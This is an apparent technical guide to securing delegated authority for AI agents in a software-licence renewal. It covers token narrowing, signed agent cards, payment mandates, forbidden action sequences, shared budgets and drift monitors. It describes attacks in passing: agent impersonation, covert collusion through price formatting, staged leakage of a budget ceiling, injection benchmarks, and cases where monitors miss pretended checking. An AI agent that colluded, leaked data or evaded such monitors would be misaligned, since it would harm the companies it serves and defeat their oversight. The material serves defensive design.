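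The company can get most of the benefit without any change to the bank's systems, because the gateway that adds the bank credential to each payment can check the narrow token first. Madden describes a similar arrangement for macaroons. In OAuth, a service can query the authorisation server to find out what a token permits, and the server can account for the caveats in its response. If an added caveat brings the expiry forward to 17:15, the server returns 17:15, so the service does not need to be able to process macaroons.

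The software that runs the agents can also enforce narrowing. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that gives a sub-agent only the tools permitted to both it and its caller, reduces its budget and carries over any requirement for human approval. It reports that the platform intervened in 94.8 per cent of events that violated a policy, while agents completed 86.9 per cent of their tasks. This approach needs no new token format, but it works only while every agent runs on the platform.

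For a company whose own agents handle the whole payment, OAuth token exchange is probably the best place to start. When the standard came out, self-issued.info, a co-author's blog, reported that Box, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce already used it in production. The standard doesn't forbid the server from issuing a token that is broader or lasts longer than the one exchanged for it, so the company would have to add that rule. The gateway would enforce the amount and payee, and allow only one payment.

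Biscuit or the Agent Identity Protocol is more attractive when agents have to narrow grants without contacting a central server, or when another company needs to verify those grants. The other company can check the signature with a public key, but it still needs a reason to trust the key's owner.

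## Crossing from one organisation's systems to another's

Inside a company, the reason to trust a key's owner is that the same security team issues every agent's identity, writes the rules and keeps the logs. But the company and its supplier share no identity provider, the system that signs people and software in and confirms who they are. The company's rules do not bind the supplier's sales agent, and neither company can read the other's logs.

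The two sides also have different interests. The sales agent's job is to get a high price for the supplier, so it may ask about the budget or recommend a more expensive edition. It isn't an attacker, and the company can't block it because the renewal needs a quote, but the planner should not trust it as much as the company's own agents.

### Seven challenges

*Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes problems that appear or get worse when agents with different owners work together. Four concern the agents' behaviour and three the data they exchange. The paper illustrates each with a plausible attack rather than an experiment, so it is useful for finding gaps but does not show how often such attacks succeed.

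| Group | Challenge | What it could mean in the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Unvetted dynamic grouping | The sales agent brings in a reseller's agent that nobody at the company has checked |
| Behaviour | Collusion control | Two suppliers' agents agree on prices before they quote |
| Behaviour | Conflicting incentives and goals | The sales agent recommends the edition that earns the supplier most |
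| Behaviour | Distributed self-tuning misalignment | The planner learns from feedback that the supplier influences, and gradually accepts higher prices |
| Data | Cross-domain provenance obscurity | The quote has the wrong product code, and nobody can trace which system introduced it |
| Data | Cross-domain context bypass | The supplier works out the budget from harmless answers by several of the company's agents |
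| Data | Cross-domain confidentiality and integrity | A service prepares the quote from encrypted data that it cannot read, so it cannot confirm that the result is genuine |

Conflicting incentives matter most in the renewal. In Ko and colleagues' example, a hospital's diagnostic agent works with a drug company's agent, whose goal is to sell its owner's products. The drug company's agent poses as a senior medical director and issues invented guidelines that favour expensive drugs. Proper authentication would prevent the impersonation, but the agent could still recommend the same drugs under its own name. Likewise, in the renewal, a signed message from the sales agent can still be a sales pitch.

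The supplier could use context bypass to learn the ceiling without asking for it. Ko and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a payroll agent for the highest salary in a department and then asks a human resources agent who earns the most there. Each answer complies with a rule against revealing individual salaries, but together they reveal one person's salary. Ko and colleagues propose a model that reads the whole conversation and keeps a running record of the facts disclosed. Each company would run its own model, so neither model could account for what the other company had learned elsewhere. A company can at least keep one record of everything its agents have told a given supplier, and could use it to catch the salary questions if both agents were its own.

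The provenance problem arises after something has gone wrong, for example when one company's compromised agent alters a revenue forecast and another company's agent trades on it. Neither company's log records the full sequence of events. Ko and colleagues suggest that agents hide identifying marks in their wording, but concede that these would have to survive rephrasing by other agents. For the renewal, it is simpler to require a signature on each quote and keep the original, which proves who sent the wrong product code but not why they sent it.

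Some of the metrics Ko and colleagues propose have the same limitation. A company can measure on its own what share of incoming messages carries a valid signature, but it needs the other company's logs to measure how many actions it can trace back to their origin.

Collusion is the hardest to detect. In the paper's example, a purchasing agent writes a price as 12.450 instead of 12.45 to tell another company's stock agent to exaggerate demand, which benefits a third company. Software could remove that signal by putting all prices in the same format, but the agents could then signal through their choice of words. If the planner asks two suppliers for quotes, the suppliers' agents may also agree on prices in a conversation the planner's company never sees.

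### Admitting an outside agent

Before the planner exchanges any messages with the sales agent, the company needs to decide what it is dealing with and what it will allow. The procedure could have six steps:

1. Establish who operates the agent. A buyer calls the supplier on a number already on file, confirms the agent's address and signing key, and adds both to the supplier record.
2. Verify the agent's signed description against that key, and repeat the check whenever the description changes.
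3. Agree what the agent may ask for. A quote requires the product code, the number of licences and the renewal date. It does not require the budget, the approver's name or a rival's price.
4. Translate the agent's credentials into local ones. If it needs to upload a quote, the company's own server gives it a short-lived token for that upload.
5. Limit what the planner tells it. Software fills in the quote request from the agreed fields and refuses to send anything else.
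6. Treat its messages as untrusted data. They can supply a price, but they cannot add a step to the plan or change the payee.

The fixed form makes negotiation harder, because the planner cannot give a reason for requesting a discount. The company could add a few more fields, such as one for a counteroffer, without allowing free text.

The sales agent may also ask for a credential or an approval in the middle of a task. A2A has a task state for this, in which the remote agent pauses until it receives one. Ghumare points out that entering this state grants no permission, and that credentials should be sent outside the conversation because every agent along the chain can read it. If the sales agent asks for a login to the company's licence records, the planner should therefore pass the request to the company's own authorisation system and never put a password in a message.

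The phone call, the list of permitted questions and the fixed form need no new technology. Verifying the description and translating credentials depend on standards at different stages of development.

### Signed agent cards

An A2A agent publishes its card at a fixed path on its owner's domain. Anyone who can replace the card can redirect the conversation. Ghumare describes attackers copying a trusted card and changing only the address.

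To sign a card, the supplier's software first puts the card's contents into a standard order and format, so that both sides work from the same bytes. It then signs the result. The planner's software repeats the formatting and checks the signature. If anyone has altered the address since the supplier signed the card, the check fails.

However, an impostor can sign its own card and include in the signature a web address where it has put its own public key. The signature will pass verification because the impostor did sign the card. Ghumare therefore separates the card's integrity, which a signature protects, from the decision to trust the organisation behind the key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* adds that a company needs a policy on which issuers it accepts, how it obtains their keys and what happens when a key is revoked. In the renewal, the planner's software should accept only the key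 that the buyer confirmed by phone.

Version 0.3 of A2A added signature fields, and version 1.0 defined exactly how to produce and check signatures. The Python and JavaScript software kits include functions for doing both, but neither side has to use them. The *Card Signing* documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents, describes signing and verification as separate options that a developer has to switch on, so a supplier may sign its card while its customers never check it. A2A also has no standard registry of agents, so each company has to keep its own list or rely on someone else's.

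### Federating the identities of running software

A signed card identifies the publisher of a description, but not the program at the other end of a connection. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, can help by giving each program, or workload, a short-lived credential based on evidence from the platform where it runs, so it doesn't need a permanent password that someone could copy. A company and its supplier can federate their systems by exchanging the public keys that verify these credentials. The company's gateway can then confirm that a message came from the workload the supplier has registered as its sales agent.

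Ordinary cloud software already uses SPIFFE. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AgentMesh, which is in public preview, uses it for agents. According to the paper, SPIFFE's main limitation is that the credential identifies a running workload but doesn't establish who wrote its code, what it may do or whose authority it carries. An attacker who takes over the sales agent's workload can use its genuine identity.

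Federation is probably worth the effort for two companies whose systems exchange messages all day, but a confirmed key and a signed quote are enough for one renewal a year.

### Turning one company's token into another's

A proven identity does not give an agent any rights in another company's systems. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, specify a way to obtain those rights without sharing an identity provider. If the sales agent needs to upload its quote to the company's purchasing system, it works like this:

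1. The sales agent finds the company's authorisation server.
2. It gives its own token to the supplier's authorisation server and asks for a grant addressed to the company's server.
3. The supplier's server signs the grant. In the specification's example, the grant lasts 60 seconds.
4. The sales agent presents the grant to the company's server, which checks it with the supplier's public key.
5. If the company's policy allows the upload, its server issues a local token.
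6. The sales agent uses the local token to upload the quote.

The purchasing system only has to process tokens from its own company. Schwenkschuster and colleagues recommend that each grant name a single destination server, because otherwise the company that receives it could use it to gain access to a third company's systems.

The internet's standards body has approved the specification, and as of August 2026 it was awaiting final editing before publication. The two companies must still trust each other's keys and decide for themselves how to establish that trust.

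When the planner makes a request to the supplier, the translation runs in the other direction, and the company has to keep internal details from the supplier, such as the $5,000 ceiling in the manager's grant to the planner. The company's server can remove this information before it signs a grant for the supplier. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) describes a newer proposal that makes this removal part of the procedure. Under the proposal, the internal token never leaves the company, and the grant contains only what the supplier's server needs.

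#### When both sides already trust one identity provider

A simpler arrangement is possible if the supplier already lets the company's employees sign in through the company's identity provider. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, extend that trust from signing in to using another application's data, which they call cross-app access. Suppose the supplier has a customer portal that lists the company's licences:

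1. The manager signs in to the planner's application through the identity provider.
2. The application asks the identity provider for a grant addressed to the portal's authorisation server.
3. It exchanges the grant for an access token from that server.
4. The planner uses the token to look up the current licence.

The manager does not have to approve the connection separately at the portal. The identity provider controls whether the application can request access, and the portal's server can still refuse the request or grant less access.

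Of these mechanisms, this one is the furthest along in actual products. The Model Context Protocol blog describes an extension based on it as stable, with Okta as the first identity provider. Clients include Claude and Visual Studio Code, and the services they connect to include Asana, Atlassian and Figma. Okta (2026) announced a beta programme with Anthropic on 18 June. WorkOS reports that the feature has since become generally available on Claude and now also supports Datadog, Notion and Slack.

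The underlying specification is less settled. It is a working draft, and the May 2026 version was due to expire on 22 November. It does not define how to record that an agent is acting for the user, so the portal may receive only the manager's identity. It also does not let an application reuse a grant with another company further along the chain.

Cancelling access can also be slow. In the draft's example, the grant expires after five minutes, but the access token it is exchanged for lasts 24 hours. If the company removed the manager's access just after the exchange, the planner might be able to keep using the portal until the next day.

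Cross-app access would help the planner read the company's own records at the supplier. It would do little to help the company judge the sales agent, which does not sign in through the company's identity provider.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

An attack in August 2025 showed how many organisations can be exposed through one trusted partner. Hundreds of companies had each given Drift, a sales chat agent from Salesloft, an OAuth token for their Salesforce systems so that it could assess potential customers. According to Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, attackers stole these tokens and used them to reach the data of more than 700 organisations. Google's threat analysts, quoted by Kolhe, date the activity from 8 August to at least 18 August.

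The attackers sent each customer's system a valid token that belonged to a familiar partner, so they did not have to fool a model. No customer's system could detect that others were receiving suspicious requests at the same time. The attack exposed support cases and contact details from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, along with 104 API tokens, which programs use to access its services.

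Kolhe, who works for Okta, emphasises that revocation was not coordinated. Drift cancelled its credentials on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not hear about the breach until 23 August. Earlier notice would have given Cloudflare three more days to replace the exposed API tokens, but it would not have prevented most of the theft, because by 20 August the attackers had been copying data for well over a week.

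Narrower tokens would probably have limited the damage more. Drift assessed sales leads, but the attackers took support cases. A token that covered only sales leads would not have given them access to those cases. Each customer could have set that limit without waiting for Drift or a new standard, though customers who also used Drift for support would have needed to give it more access.

It also helps to tie each token to a private key, an option that Parecki and colleagues include in their draft. The client must prove that it holds the key whenever it uses the token, so a stolen token is useless on its own. This would not help if the attackers had also stolen the key or taken control of the servers that used it.

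A protocol for coordinated revocation exists, although Kolhe describes it as missing. DeCock explains that the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, published in 2025, lets companies notify one another of events such as a cancelled session or a changed credential. The profile left developers so many choices that two systems could both follow it and still fail to work together. A stricter version was in public review in the summer of 2026, with a vote due to end on 10 October.

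In the renewal, the company can avoid most of this risk by giving the sales agent a token for one upload instead of standing access, since a stolen token would be of little use the next day. The contract should also require the supplier to report a breach promptly to a named person, because an automatic signal works only if both companies have set it up.

### InterSAGE

Cards, workload identities and translated tokens each solve part of the problem. Zou and colleagues propose InterSAGE, published in August 2026, to combine them in four layers that work alongside MCP and A2A:

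- **Identity:** a signed card ties an agent to its developer, its code, its operator and the setting in which it runs.
- **Discovery:** whoever supplies a skill or tool signs a statement that this particular agent has it, so an agent cannot simply copy another's description.
- **Trust negotiation:** the two agents prove their identities and agree on limits for the session.
- **Accountability:** each agent signs a record of its actions, and every entry includes a code computed from the previous one.

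The session limits are an intersection. If S_A and S_B are the most that each agent may ever do, and S_policy is what the receiving agent's owner is willing to allow, then the session permits

S_session = S_policy ∩ S_A ∩ S_B

A mistake in the owner's policy therefore cannot give an agent more authority than its signed card allows. This safeguard is useful, but an intersection suits agents with similar jobs better than a buyer and a seller. The planner may request quotes but not issue them, and the sales agent may do the reverse, so the formula, taken literally, would allow neither action.

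InterSAGE makes up for the lack of a shared identity provider with a Global Agent Registry that signs every agent's card. One organisation could run the registry, or several could run it together. Either way, the company and the supplier would both have to trust it. Zou and colleagues' security argument also assumes that nobody has stolen the registry's main key.

The argument also depends on each agent's kernel, the protected software that holds its signing key, recording actions faithfully. But the supplier may run the sales agent's kernel. The linked records would reveal a change made by someone without the key, but a dishonest supplier running the kernel could leave out an action or sign a new version of the whole history. Zou and colleagues suggest periodically registering a code for the record with an outside timestamping service. This would make later rewriting detectable, but it would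 not reveal an action the supplier never recorded.

The steps for proving identity also need work. As published, each agent signs a random number it chose itself. In a standard challenge, each signs a number the other chose, which proves the signature is new. Without this, an attacker might be able to record the sales agent's reply to one customer and replay it to another. The agents also derive their shared secret from values they send each other, so an eavesdropper who saw all those values could calculate the secret. An encrypted connection would hide the values, but Zou and colleagues' threat model includes an attacker who can intercept messages on every network path.

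Zou and colleagues call their work a positioning paper and leave detailed proofs and performance tests to later publications. For now, InterSAGE is more useful as a list of questions to ask a supplier than as something to install.

### Payments across a buyer, a merchant and a bank

A payment involves at least three parties who need to agree on what the buyer authorised. According to the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) website, payment systems assume a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted site. When an agent pays, the merchant and the bank need other evidence that a person agreed. Google announced the protocol in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. Version 0.2 added payments that an agent can make while the user is absent.

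The evidence consists of mandates, which are signed digital statements. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate for what the buyer is purchasing and a linked payment mandate for the payment. Older descriptions may refer to version 0.1's intent, cart and payment mandates. FARIGATE, the documentation of a tool that verifies agent payments, explains that version 0.2 uses open and closed mandates instead.

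An open mandate states the limits within which an agent may act, and a closed mandate records the purchase it actually made. Suppose the supplier sells the licence through an online checkout that supports the protocol. The renewal could then work as follows:

1. The manager signs open mandates that specify the product, the supplier, a maximum of $5,000 and an expiry time of 18:00. They also contain the payment agent's public key.
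2. The supplier prepares a checkout for $4,200 and signs its terms.
3. The payment agent confirms that the checkout is within the manager's limits and signs the closed mandates with its own key.
4. The parties that receive the mandates check the signatures and compare the purchase with the manager's limits.
5. If everything matches, the payment goes ahead and the parties keep receipts.

Eco, a vendor, notes in its published summary of the specification that the manager's device does not have to sign again in the third step. It also notes that the money moves through an ordinary payment system, not through the protocol.

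UCP, a commerce protocol that works with AP2, requires the checkout mandate to include the merchant's signed terms, so the buyer's signature covers both those terms and the merchant's signature. This prevents the supplier from later claiming that it offered a different price, or the company from claiming that its agent accepted different terms.

| Party | Mandate it receives | What it can check |
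|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Checkout | The manager authorised this agent's key to buy this product, and the agent accepted the supplier's terms |
| Bank or card network, and the supplier's payment processor | Payment | The payee, amount and time are within the manager's limits |

The division in the table follows the blog No Hacks. The secret $5,000 ceiling should be in the payment mandate, because the supplier receives the checkout mandate. But the supplier's payment processor receives the payment mandate, so the supplier could still learn the ceiling in time for next year's negotiation. The format lets a sender hide selected fields, but a party that cannot see the ceiling cannot check it, so the company has to decide who will enforce it before deciding who may read it. The company's own payment tool could enforce the ceiling, with the mandate authorising only $4,200 once the quote has arrived.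 The manager would then have to sign after seeing the price.

A mandate, like a narrow token, cannot prove that the manager chose the right product or that the agent made a good choice within its limits. If a web page persuades the agent to accept a $4,900 offer instead of a $4,200 one, the mandates will not show this influence, because the manager authorised both amounts.

A valid signature gives the company good evidence in a dispute over the terms. If the supplier delivers a different product from the one in its signed checkout, the company can prove the difference. The signature does not establish who was using the manager's device or whether the supplier will deliver.

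Adoption is still limited. Lumar's *AP2* classified it as in early pilots in July 2026. Many business suppliers also invoice for payment by bank transfer, which may not involve a checkout. In that case, a signed quote and the payment rule provide much of the same protection without the bank having to interpret a mandate.

### What a verified partner can still do

The supplier's genuine agent can still make false claims. For example, it might say that the company's edition is no longer available or that a discount ends tonight. A signature makes the supplier answerable for the claim later, but the planner has to decide now. It can compare the quote with last year's price and the contract, and return the decision to the manager if the sales agent insists on a different edition. The company should not shorten its checks because a seller sets an urgent deadline.

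A partner that is honest when the company admits it can also be compromised a month later. Session smuggling works just as well from a verified agent, because it relies on trust built up by earlier messages. Zou and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that trick an agent into misusing authority it properly holds. The company should therefore keep its limits the same however long the relationship has lasted. If the sales agent suddenly asks for a new kind of access, a buyer should call the phone number on file to confirm the reason, rather than asking the agent.

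Verification is weakest against collusion, because two verified agents can sign every message correctly while cooperating against the company. The company can request quotes from sellers with different owners and keep each quote secret from the other sellers, but it cannot observe messages between the sellers' agents. Past prices offer some independent evidence. If both quotes rise by 30 per cent in the same week, a buyer can look for an explanation or approach another seller before the licence expires.

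## Checking combinations of steps that are each allowed

Even a fully verified supplier can learn the $5,000 ceiling if the planner reads the purchase request and later mentions the figure in a message. A check can prevent this leak only if it considers what has already happened in the run.

Developers already write rules of this kind. *FAVA* (2026) analysed the instruction files of AI-agent projects on GitHub and found that 90 per cent had rules about order, such as not committing code before running the tests. Those files only instruct a model, whereas *Sapien* (2026) describes software that enforces such rules. The software can require an agent to list the past week's transactions before sending money, and then allow payments only to senders and for amounts that appear in that list.

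### Scopes that include forbidden combinations

Muruaga proposes a design called the Agentic Principal Chain. Software outside the model keeps a signed record for each session, covering every agent that works on the task. Each agent's scope has four parts:

S = (R, A, D, X)

R is the set of resources the agent may use, A is the set of action types it may take, and D is the set of data classes it may handle. X lists pairs of action types that must not both occur in one session. Engineers assign each tool to one action type, such as "read" or "send externally".

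When one agent delegates to another, the software joins the delegating agent's scope with the scope of the receiving agent's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

After a handoff, the receiving agent keeps only the permissions that are in both its own scope and the sending agent's, and it must obey the prohibitions in both. Suppose a planner may read contracts and message suppliers, and it hands a task to a records agent whose role allows it to read and edit contracts. For that task, the records agent may only read contracts, and it may not carry out any combination of steps that the planner's scope forbids. An attenuated token narrows permissions in a similar way, but it doesn't record what the agents have already done.

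The session also has six budgets, which can shrink but never grow as work passes down the chain. They limit the number of handoffs, the cumulative blast radius, irreversible actions, data sensitivity, combinations of actions across domains, and computing costs. For the blast-radius budget, each resource has a score between 0 and 1. By default, the number of people or systems affected and the difficulty of undoing the action each make up 40 per cent of the score, and data sensitivity makes up 20 per cent. The default ceiling falls by 30 per cent at each handoff. In Muruaga's example, an external email scores 0.78. If the manager's ceiling were 2, an agent two handoffs down would have a ceiling of 0.98, enough for one external email but not two.

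For every request, the software makes six checks and refuses the call if any of them fails:

1. **Identity:** the caller is a known member of the chain.
2. **Scope:** the action, resource and data class are permitted, the action does not complete a forbidden combination, and every budget has room for it.
3. **Context:** the request belongs to this task and this version of the policy, so nobody can replay it from another session.
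4. **Approval:** an action with a high impact score has a single-use approval for exactly that action.
5. **Evidence:** the log is available to record the action.
6. **Intent:** the action fits the task that the manager declared at the start.

### The two theorems

The blast-radius theorem concerns the resources that an agent could still reach if an attacker took it over. Let p₀ be the manager, p₁ the planner and p₂ the payment agent. If β(p) is an agent's blast-radius ceiling and c(p) is the amount already used, the agent can reach

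BR(p) = {r ∈ R(p) : blast(r) ≤ β(p) − c(p)}

The theorem is that BR(pᵢ) ⊆ BR(pᵢ₋₁) at every handoff. The joining rule ensures that the payment agent has no resource that the planner lacks. The payment agent's ceiling is no higher than the planner's, and its running total includes everything the planner has used, so its remaining budget is no larger. Any resource that fits within the payment agent's limits therefore fits within the planner's. This remains true only if the software updates the payment agent's total when the planner uses more of its budget after the handoff, and if the scores are the same for every agent.

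The combination theorem concerns outcomes that the company forbids, such as leaking the ceiling. Suppose that for every forbidden outcome o, X contains a pair {a, b} such that o cannot happen unless both a and b occur. Then no sequence of admitted actions produces a forbidden outcome. A sequence that produced o would have to include both a and b. When the agent proposed the later of the two, the earlier one would already be in the session record, so the software would refuse the later one.

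This short proof depends on some demanding assumptions:

- The list of forbidden combinations is complete, and engineers have assigned every tool to the right action type.
- The software admits requests one at a time. If it checked a read by one agent and a message by another simultaneously, neither check would find the other action in the record.
- The list does not change during the session.
- No attacker controls the enforcement software, its signing keys, the identity provider or the log.

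Muruaga has not checked the proofs by computer. *Agenra* (2026), another system that tracks what agents have done, checks every call with code written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

### The price ceiling again

For the renewal, the company could make reading the ceiling its own action type and forbid the pair {read ceiling, message supplier}. When the planner opens the purchase request, the software records that the session has read the ceiling. If the planner then asks the sales agent for a price, the software blocks the message. It would also block a message that did not mention money, because the rule depends only on the types of action.

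Asking for the price first does not solve the problem. The software blocks the pair of steps in either order, so once the planner has sent a message, it cannot read the ceiling. Giving the negotiation to another agent in the same session would not help either, because the record covers all the session's agents.

A third agent can still leak the ceiling by a route that the pair does not cover:

| Step | Action type | Result under the pair rule |
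|---|---|---|
| The planner reads the purchase request | Read ceiling | Allowed |
| The planner saves its notes, including the ceiling, in a shared folder | Write shared file | Allowed |
| The research agent opens the notes | Read shared file | Allowed |
| The research agent types "under $5,000" into the supplier's search box | Submit web form | Allowed |

The company could forbid {read ceiling, submit web form}, but that would also block harmless searches. Muruaga instead proposes forbidding a longer, ordered sequence, here (read ceiling, write shared file, submit web form). The software would refuse a search that completes this sequence, even if unrelated steps came in between. It would allow the search if no agent had written to the shared file. But the planner could also put the ceiling in its instructions to the research agent, and blocking that route would need another rule. The map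 of routes from the ceiling to the supplier is therefore the best starting point for the list of forbidden sequences.

The manager's declared task could also remove the protection, because in Muruaga's design a task that explicitly authorises both actions in a forbidden pair can lift the ban. A manager who declares that the planner will read the whole purchase request and negotiate with the supplier has authorised the combination that leaks the ceiling. Declared tasks cannot lift bans on ordered sequences, so it would be safer to write the rule as the sequence (read ceiling, message supplier).

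Data labels would handle some of these cases more precisely because they follow the figure itself. Rules about action types are easier to add to existing agents, but they cannot distinguish a message that contains the ceiling from one that doesn't. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) combines the two approaches by checking the content and origin of a pending action as well as the session's history.

### What the tests found

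Muruaga's evaluation covers 3,154 test instances, some of which use the same tasks. In 609 instances from AgentDojo, the test software inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate call. In the InjecAgent and ASB tests, the software checked prepared sequences without running a model.

| Test | Type of attack | Successful attacks, unprotected → protected |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Sending data or money out | 75–100% → 0% |
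| AgentDojo | Destroying data | 38.6% → 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulation, such as changing a scheduled payment | 90.5% → 12.1% |
| InjecAgent | Stealing data | 100% → 0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm | 100% → 60.4% |
| ASB | Disruption | 100% → 0% |
| ASB | Stealthy attacks | 100% → 30% |

The design works best against harm that requires a combination of actions. Many of the direct-harm attacks need only one allowed action, so a rule about pairs cannot detect them. The intent check accounted for most of the fall in manipulation and destruction, and the combination theorem does not apply to that check.

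The results also depend heavily on the list and the action types. When Muruaga removed one pair from the InjecAgent list, the success rate for data theft rose from zero to 39.9 per cent. The ASB attacks that got through used two tools that export data but were classified in the test as tools for writing. If the test had classified them correctly, an existing rule would have blocked both.

On 949 AgentDojo tasks that contained attacks, the checks lowered the completion rate by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve such actions. When the software refused them all, success on the banking tasks fell from 68.8 to 50.0 per cent. The checks took less than a millisecond.

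Inserting the attack call tests enforcement well, but it doesn't test whether a company would write a complete list for its own systems. Muruaga wrote the rules for these tests and corrected faulty ones before the final runs. The inserted attacks did not adapt to refusals or mix several hostile calls with legitimate ones. Muruaga also tried 24 attack variants designed with full knowledge of the system, which blocked 23. The evidence on handoffs comes from 99 scripted scenarios, all of which gave the expected result.

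The AgentDojo results also don't show that combination rules add much to good limits on single calls. Muruaga ran Progent, with handwritten rules, on some of the same tasks. Both systems stopped every attack, and agents completed 1.6 percentage points more tasks under Progent. The case for combination rules is stronger when a task needs two calls that are dangerous together, as in the renewal.

### Recognising known attack sequences

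*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that looks for known harmful sequences of actions. One of its seven patterns is reading sensitive data, encoding it and sending it out. Another is listing files, disabling a safety measure and deleting many files at once. Each step must match a type of action and certain text, such as part of a command. The system raises its risk rating when enough steps have occurred in the right order, so it can warn before the sequence is complete.

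The patterns are ready to use, whereas Muruaga's lists require someone to work out which outcomes a particular company forbids. However, the patterns mostly describe attacks on computers, and none of them would match reading a purchase request and then discussing a budget with a supplier.

AgentTrust gave the right verdict in 95.0 per cent of 300 test scenarios, but this is evidence for its 170 rules about single actions, not for its sequence tracker. When Yang switched off the tracker, accuracy did not change on this test or on another with 630 scenarios. Both tests presented one action at a time and cleared the history in between, so the tracker had no sequences to detect. The tracker also added about 1.6 milliseconds per action, most of the system's delay. Tracking sequences is a plausible idea, but its benefit has not been measured. Yang acknowledges this and proposes a test made of multi-step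 attacks.

### Checking whether the run still matches the task

Some runs go wrong in ways that nobody has listed. He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, describe a monitor that asks whether everything done so far still amounts to the task the user delegated. It measures three kinds of departure:

- **Role:** the agent exceeds the scope it received.
- **Goal:** the agent pursues a different objective.
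- **Evidence:** the agent's actions or claims lack support in the task or in what it has observed.

Before the run, a language model lists what the agent must establish or complete. At each step, the model fills in a fixed set of fields, such as whether the action serves the current goal. Ordinary software turns these into scores r, g and e, each between 0 (no departure) and 1. It then calculates

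uₜ = αᵣr + α_g g + αₑe + λφ
sₜ = γsₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here uₜ is the departure at the current step, and sₜ is a running total that gives earlier departures gradually less weight. The weights αᵣ, α_g and αₑ add up to 1. The term φ adds to the score only when all three departures exceed 0.4, so that moderate departures of all three kinds can together trigger an alarm. The monitor raises an alarm if either uₜ or sₜ crosses its threshold, or if one of its other rules requires intervention.

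He and colleagues tested the monitor on 248 runs based on 80 tasks in desktop computing, finance and clinical records. In 81 runs, the agent began properly and then drifted from the task. With GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B filling in the fields, the monitor's F1 score for detecting drift was above 93 per cent in every domain. F1 combines the share of bad runs caught with the share of alarms that were correct. At least 95.8 per cent of the normal runs in each domain raised no alarm.

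The monitor did much worse on 87 runs in which the agent appeared to follow the task but relied on weak evidence, left something undone or continued after finishing. The median F1 score was 18.2 per cent, and scores ranged from zero to 98.4 per cent. They were highest in desktop tasks, where completion usually changes something on the screen. In finance and clinical tasks that only involve reading, careful checking can look the same as pretending to check.

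He and colleagues also tested nine measures that score each step on its own, using another set of runs in which agents misused legitimate tools. The best reached an AUC of 73.49 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance. Scoring whole runs for role, goal and evidence raised this to between 97 and 99 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the second method because it scores completed runs rather than individual steps.

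In the renewal, this monitor might detect the planner starting to negotiate for extra products. It would probably miss the leaked ceiling, because discussing the price serves the goal and is part of the planner's role. It also needs roughly one model call per step. Because that model reads the agent's observations, hostile text could reach it. The company could use the monitor's alarms to alert a buyer and rely on fixed rules to block known combinations.

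### Budgets that several agents share

Repeating a permitted action can cause harm even if the repeated actions match no forbidden combination. Suppose a manager gives the planner $5,000, and the planner tells two payment agents that each may spend up to $5,000. Together they can spend $10,000 without either exceeding its limit. The blast-radius theorem does not prevent this, because it compares an agent with the one above it and does not limit the combined spending of two agents at the same level.

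*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) gives a rule that does. If an agent A has a budget B_A and spends c_A itself, the budgets it gives to its sub-agents must satisfy

c_A + ΣB_child ≤ B_A

Applying this at every handoff keeps the whole tree within the original budget. *Concordat* (2026) does so by subtracting a sub-agent's share from its parent's allowance. In an early version, a planner could increase its own allowance by giving a sub-agent a negative amount. The next version fixed this, but the mistake shows why even simple budget software needs testing with invalid inputs.

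A shared balance also works if only one agent can change it at a time. Without that restriction, two agents may both see $5,000 available and both spend $4,200 before either updates the total. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, mainly for model use, and links 11 catalogued incidents to this kind of race. The cases come from public bug reports, so they do not show how common overspending is. In Khan's experiment, overspending occurred in all 30 runs with an unprotected counter and in none of the 30 with a properly locked one.

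Lost messages create another problem. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example that could happen in the renewal. Suppose a manager authorises two payments, and the planner gives one to each of two agents:

1. Agent B makes its payment.
2. Agent A sends its payment to the bank, but the reply gets lost.
3. The planner assumes that A's payment failed and gives the unused authority to B.
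4. B makes another payment.
5. The bank completes A's original payment.

The company has now made three payments, although only two were authorised. To prevent this, Zhu and Wang keep the money reserved until the payment system confirms that the payment succeeded or can no longer happen. A timeout is not proof of either outcome. The drawback is that some of the budget may remain unavailable for a long time.

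They also prove that overspending is possible whenever two disconnected agents are both free to spend the same unallocated dollar. Neither agent can tell whether the other is active, so both may approve a payment. To prevent this, the planner has to divide the money before the agents lose contact, or at least one agent has to wait. These guarantees apply only if every payment goes through the controlled gateway.

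A company also has to recheck its workflows when it changes such limits. According to Agenra, a more permissive rule can break a legitimate task if an early call uses up authority that a later call needs.

### Many small reads

An agent can also accumulate information through steps that are each allowed. The records agent may need one contract to renew a licence, but reading 200 contracts one at a time would reveal the company's purchasing strategy. A limit on the size of each query would not stop this.

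Wu (2026), in *FactGate*, describes a gateway that counts the distinct facts released to a task and all its sub-tasks. If K is the set already released and F the set that a new query would release, the gateway allows the query only if

|K ∪ F| ≤ B

where B is the approved limit. Reading the same fact again uses none of the allowance, and splitting the work among more agents does not increase it. The system keeps separate limits for the results, the underlying data used to produce them, and the questions answered.

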